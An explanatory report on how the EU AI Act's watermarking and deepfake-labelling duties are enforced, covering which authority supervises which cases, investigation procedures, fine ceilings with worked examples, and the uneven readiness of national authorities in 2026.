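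The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text. A fine from the AI Office is therefore a Commission decision, which a company can challenge only in the EU courts.

National authorities remain responsible for some systems even where one company built both the model and the system. These are systems related to products under EU product-safety law, safety systems in critical infrastructure, certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, and high-risk systems used in the administration of justice. These exceptions will rarely matter for marking and labelling, though a talking doll could fall under one because the products include toys. The exceptions do not apply to systems built into very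 large platforms.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, supervises AI systems that EU institutions provide or use. The European Court of Auditors, which signed the deployer section of the code, therefore answers to the Supervisor rather than to the AI Office or a national authority.

The AI Office's exclusive power covers the providers of the systems concerned, but covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. National authorities therefore enforce most of the labelling duty.

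### Five cases

| Case | Duty at issue | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI lab's chatbot, built on the lab's own model | Marking | AI Office | One company developed the model and the system |
| A start-up's image tool, built on another firm's model | Marking | National authority | Unrelated companies developed the model and the system |
| An image generator built into a very large platform | Marking | AI Office | The generator is part of a designated platform, whoever made the model |
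| An advertising agency that makes a deepfake with the lab's tool | Labelling | National authority | The agency is a deployer outside the lab's group |
| A newspaper that publishes a deepfake | Labelling | National authority | The newspaper is a deployer outside the provider's group |

Two authorities can enforce duties relating to the same image. If the agency publishes a fake celebrity endorsement without a watermark or label, the AI Office can pursue the lab over the missing watermark, but only a national authority can pursue the agency over the missing label.

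The start-up's supervisor could change even if its users saw no difference in the tool. If the lab bought the start-up and the tool ran on the lab's model, supervision would pass to the AI Office. If the tool ran on a model the start-up had trained itself, the supervisor would depend on whether that model counted as general-purpose, which is not obvious for a model that only makes pictures.

Under recital 32 of the amending regulation, the platform's generator is assessed first through the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act, though the AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act. The recital also says that officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An official who learned from a platform's risk assessment that its generator had no watermark might therefore have to ask for the information again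 under the AI Act.

The newspaper would remain under its national authority even if it had made the deepfake with the platform's generator, because it would still be a deployer outside the platform's group.

### How an AI Office case runs

A case can start with the AI Office's own suspicion, a complaint or a request from a national authority. Any person or company may complain under Article 85. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes an online tool that the Commission launched for complaints about suspected breaches within the AI Office's exclusive remit. The AI Office can gather facts before it formally opens an investigation. To open one, it needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and must notify the company.

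The AI Office can ask a company for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. The company need not answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. It must answer a formal decision, though it can challenge the decision in court. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it, and keep relevant data.

During an inspection, officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They must tell the national authority beforehand, and if the company obstructs them, that authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's file.

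Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company may see the evidence on terms negotiated with the AI Office, which sets the terms if they cannot agree. It has no right to see the AI Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

The Commission published draft rules on these procedures on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. According to Rijo, companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, broadly supports the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but asks for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information. Such protection could matter for Article 50,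 since rivals and researchers are well placed to notice when a watermark fails.

At the end, the AI Office either closes the case or adopts a decision finding non-compliance. The decision can include a fine and an order to fix the problem within a reasonable time. The AI Office may also reclaim the full cost of its work on the breach. It must publish the decision with the company's name and any penalty. Before restricting a system or taking it off a national market, the AI Office must notify that country's authority.

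The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk for the company.

The AI Office has five years to act, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it stops. If a generator never marks its images, the five years would start only once the provider had fixed it. Under the draft rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

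National authorities follow their own country's procedural law and answer to its courts. According to the European Commission's page on these authorities, they can monitor systems remotely, demand documents, order corrections, impose penalties and propose joint investigations with the Commission. A company active in several countries may have to deal with several authorities.

### Commitments that do bind

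The Act also uses the word "commitments", but in a different sense from the code. Under Article 75b, a company under investigation can offer commitments to change its conduct, and the AI Office can make them binding by decision and close the case. The company avoids a finding that it broke the law, but it then cannot withdraw by sending a letter, as a signatory of the code can.

If a provider under investigation promises, for example, to add a second watermark within six months, the AI Office can make that promise binding. If the provider then misses the deadline, the AI Office can reopen the case and fine it for breaking the promise, without having to prove that its marking was inadequate under Article 50(2). A company could also offer measures from the code, which would then bind only that company.

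### When a national authority refers a case

A national authority that suspects a company the AI Office supervises cannot take the case itself. Under Article 75(2a), it can ask the AI Office to act. The request goes through the country's single point of contact, which deals with the Commission and other member states on the Act. It must name the company, describe the facts and the provisions at issue, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion.

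The AI Office must take utmost account of the request and reply within four months, stating either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. The Act sets no deadline for finishing a case. A deepfake could influence an election long before the AI Office decides whether to investigate the generator behind it, although a national authority could meanwhile pursue whoever published it without a label. The amended article gives national authorities no way to contest a refusal.

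Article 75a(2) also lets an authority send a request, but it requires only a "reason to suspect" a breach and sets no time limit for a reply. An authority that wants an answer within four months should therefore use Article 75(2a).

### The size of the fines

Article 99(4) sets the ceiling of €15 million or 3% for both providers and deployers. Article 99(5) sets a lower ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In both cases, the limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower of the two for small and medium-sized enterprises.

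Since July 2026, the lower figure has also applied to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as medium-sized enterprises but with fewer than 750 employees and within limits on turnover or assets. The maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million was €15 million under the 2024 text and is now €3 million.

| Company and worldwide annual turnover | Breach of Article 50 | Misleading information | AI Office's periodic penalty, per day |
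|---|---|---|---|
| Large, €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million | about €274,000 |
| Large, €300 million | €15 million | €7.5 million | about €41,000 |
| Small mid-cap, €100 million | €3 million | €1 million | about €13,700 |
| Small or medium-sized, €20 million | €600,000 | €200,000 | about €2,700 |

For the company with a turnover of €2 billion, 3% is €60 million, well above the fixed sum. For the one with €300 million, 3% is €9 million, so the ceiling is the fixed €15 million, which is 5% of its turnover. The fixed sum is largest relative to turnover for companies just too large to be small mid-caps, and it no longer affects the ceiling once turnover reaches €500 million. A small subsidiary of a large group will not usually benefit from the lower figure, because the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise counts linked companies together.

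A separate periodic penalty can be used to make a company comply, for example by answering an information request, admitting inspectors or carrying out a decision. Article 75c caps it at 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For the largest company in the table, that is about €274,000 a day, based on average daily turnover of about €5.5 million. At that rate, the total would pass 3% of annual turnover after 219 days, so a company that refused to comply for eight months could owe more for the delay than for the original breach. The Act gives this power to the AI Office, while the equivalent for national authorities depends on national law.

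The Act sets a higher maximum fine for refusing a formal information request from the AI Office than for giving a misleading answer, because refusal falls in the 3% tier.

Some deepfakes fall under a more severe rule. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to conditions on when a provider or user is liable. Labelling the image as AI-generated would not be a defence. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

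Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a ministry that published an unlabelled deepfake might face a fine in one country and none in another. In some countries, courts rather than authorities impose the fines.

### Can signing the code reduce a fine?

Signing the code can probably help reduce a fine, but the Act does not guarantee it. Article 99(7) lists the factors authorities must consider when they set a fine, including the seriousness and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional or negligent, how far the company cooperated and what it did to limit the harm. Following a code of practice is not on the list. But Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, explicitly requires the Commission to take account of commitments in codes. The General Data Protection Regulation also lists adherence to an approved code as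 a factor.

Adherence to the marking and labelling code has to count under one of the broader factors in Article 99(7). The article allows for any other mitigating factor, and requires authorities to consider a company's responsibility in light of its technical and organisational measures. A provider that had tested its watermark as the code requires and repaired it promptly would have good evidence on both points. Signing the code would be much weaker evidence on its own, and could even count against a company that had ignored its commitments, because the company would struggle to claim it didn't know what was expected.

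### Enforcement so far

The authorities have had little time to enforce the duties. Enforcement of most of the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The marking duty has covered older generators only since 2 December.

The AI Office's first known steps concern other parts of the Act. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that its first formal requests for information, sent to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, concerned the rules for those models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. The transparency duties were on the AI Board's agenda on 17 September, along with enforcement priorities,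 according to Brinsa (2026) in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*.

An investigation under Article 50 could be under way without the public knowing. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding commitments, but Article 75d does not require it to announce that it has opened a case or received a complaint. Complaints may also be pending at national level.

Staffing may slow enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The amending regulation requires adequate resources for the AI Office, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. Missing watermarks are unlikely to be the first enforcement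 priority while AI agents are breaking into real computer systems.

The larger gap is at national level, where authorities are responsible for most labelling cases. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. In April the list had final entries for Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, and provisional ones for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. France, Germany and Poland were not listed.

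As of 17 June, according to a fuller count on artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had named both kinds of authority that the Act requires, 12 had made partial progress and six had named none. The count slightly understates readiness for Article 50, because one of the two, the notifying authority, oversees certification bodies and has no role in marking or labelling.

Ireland has designated about 15 authorities under the AI Act, Euronews (2025) reported, so someone complaining about a newspaper's deepfake may first have to work out which one is responsible. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database of national regulators, may help.

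Member states must also adopt their own penalty rules, and there appears to be no public list of those that have. A country without such rules may be unable to fine anyone, whatever the ceiling in Article 99. If the country adopts them only in 2027, a publisher could argue that they cannot apply to a deepfake published in autumn 2026.
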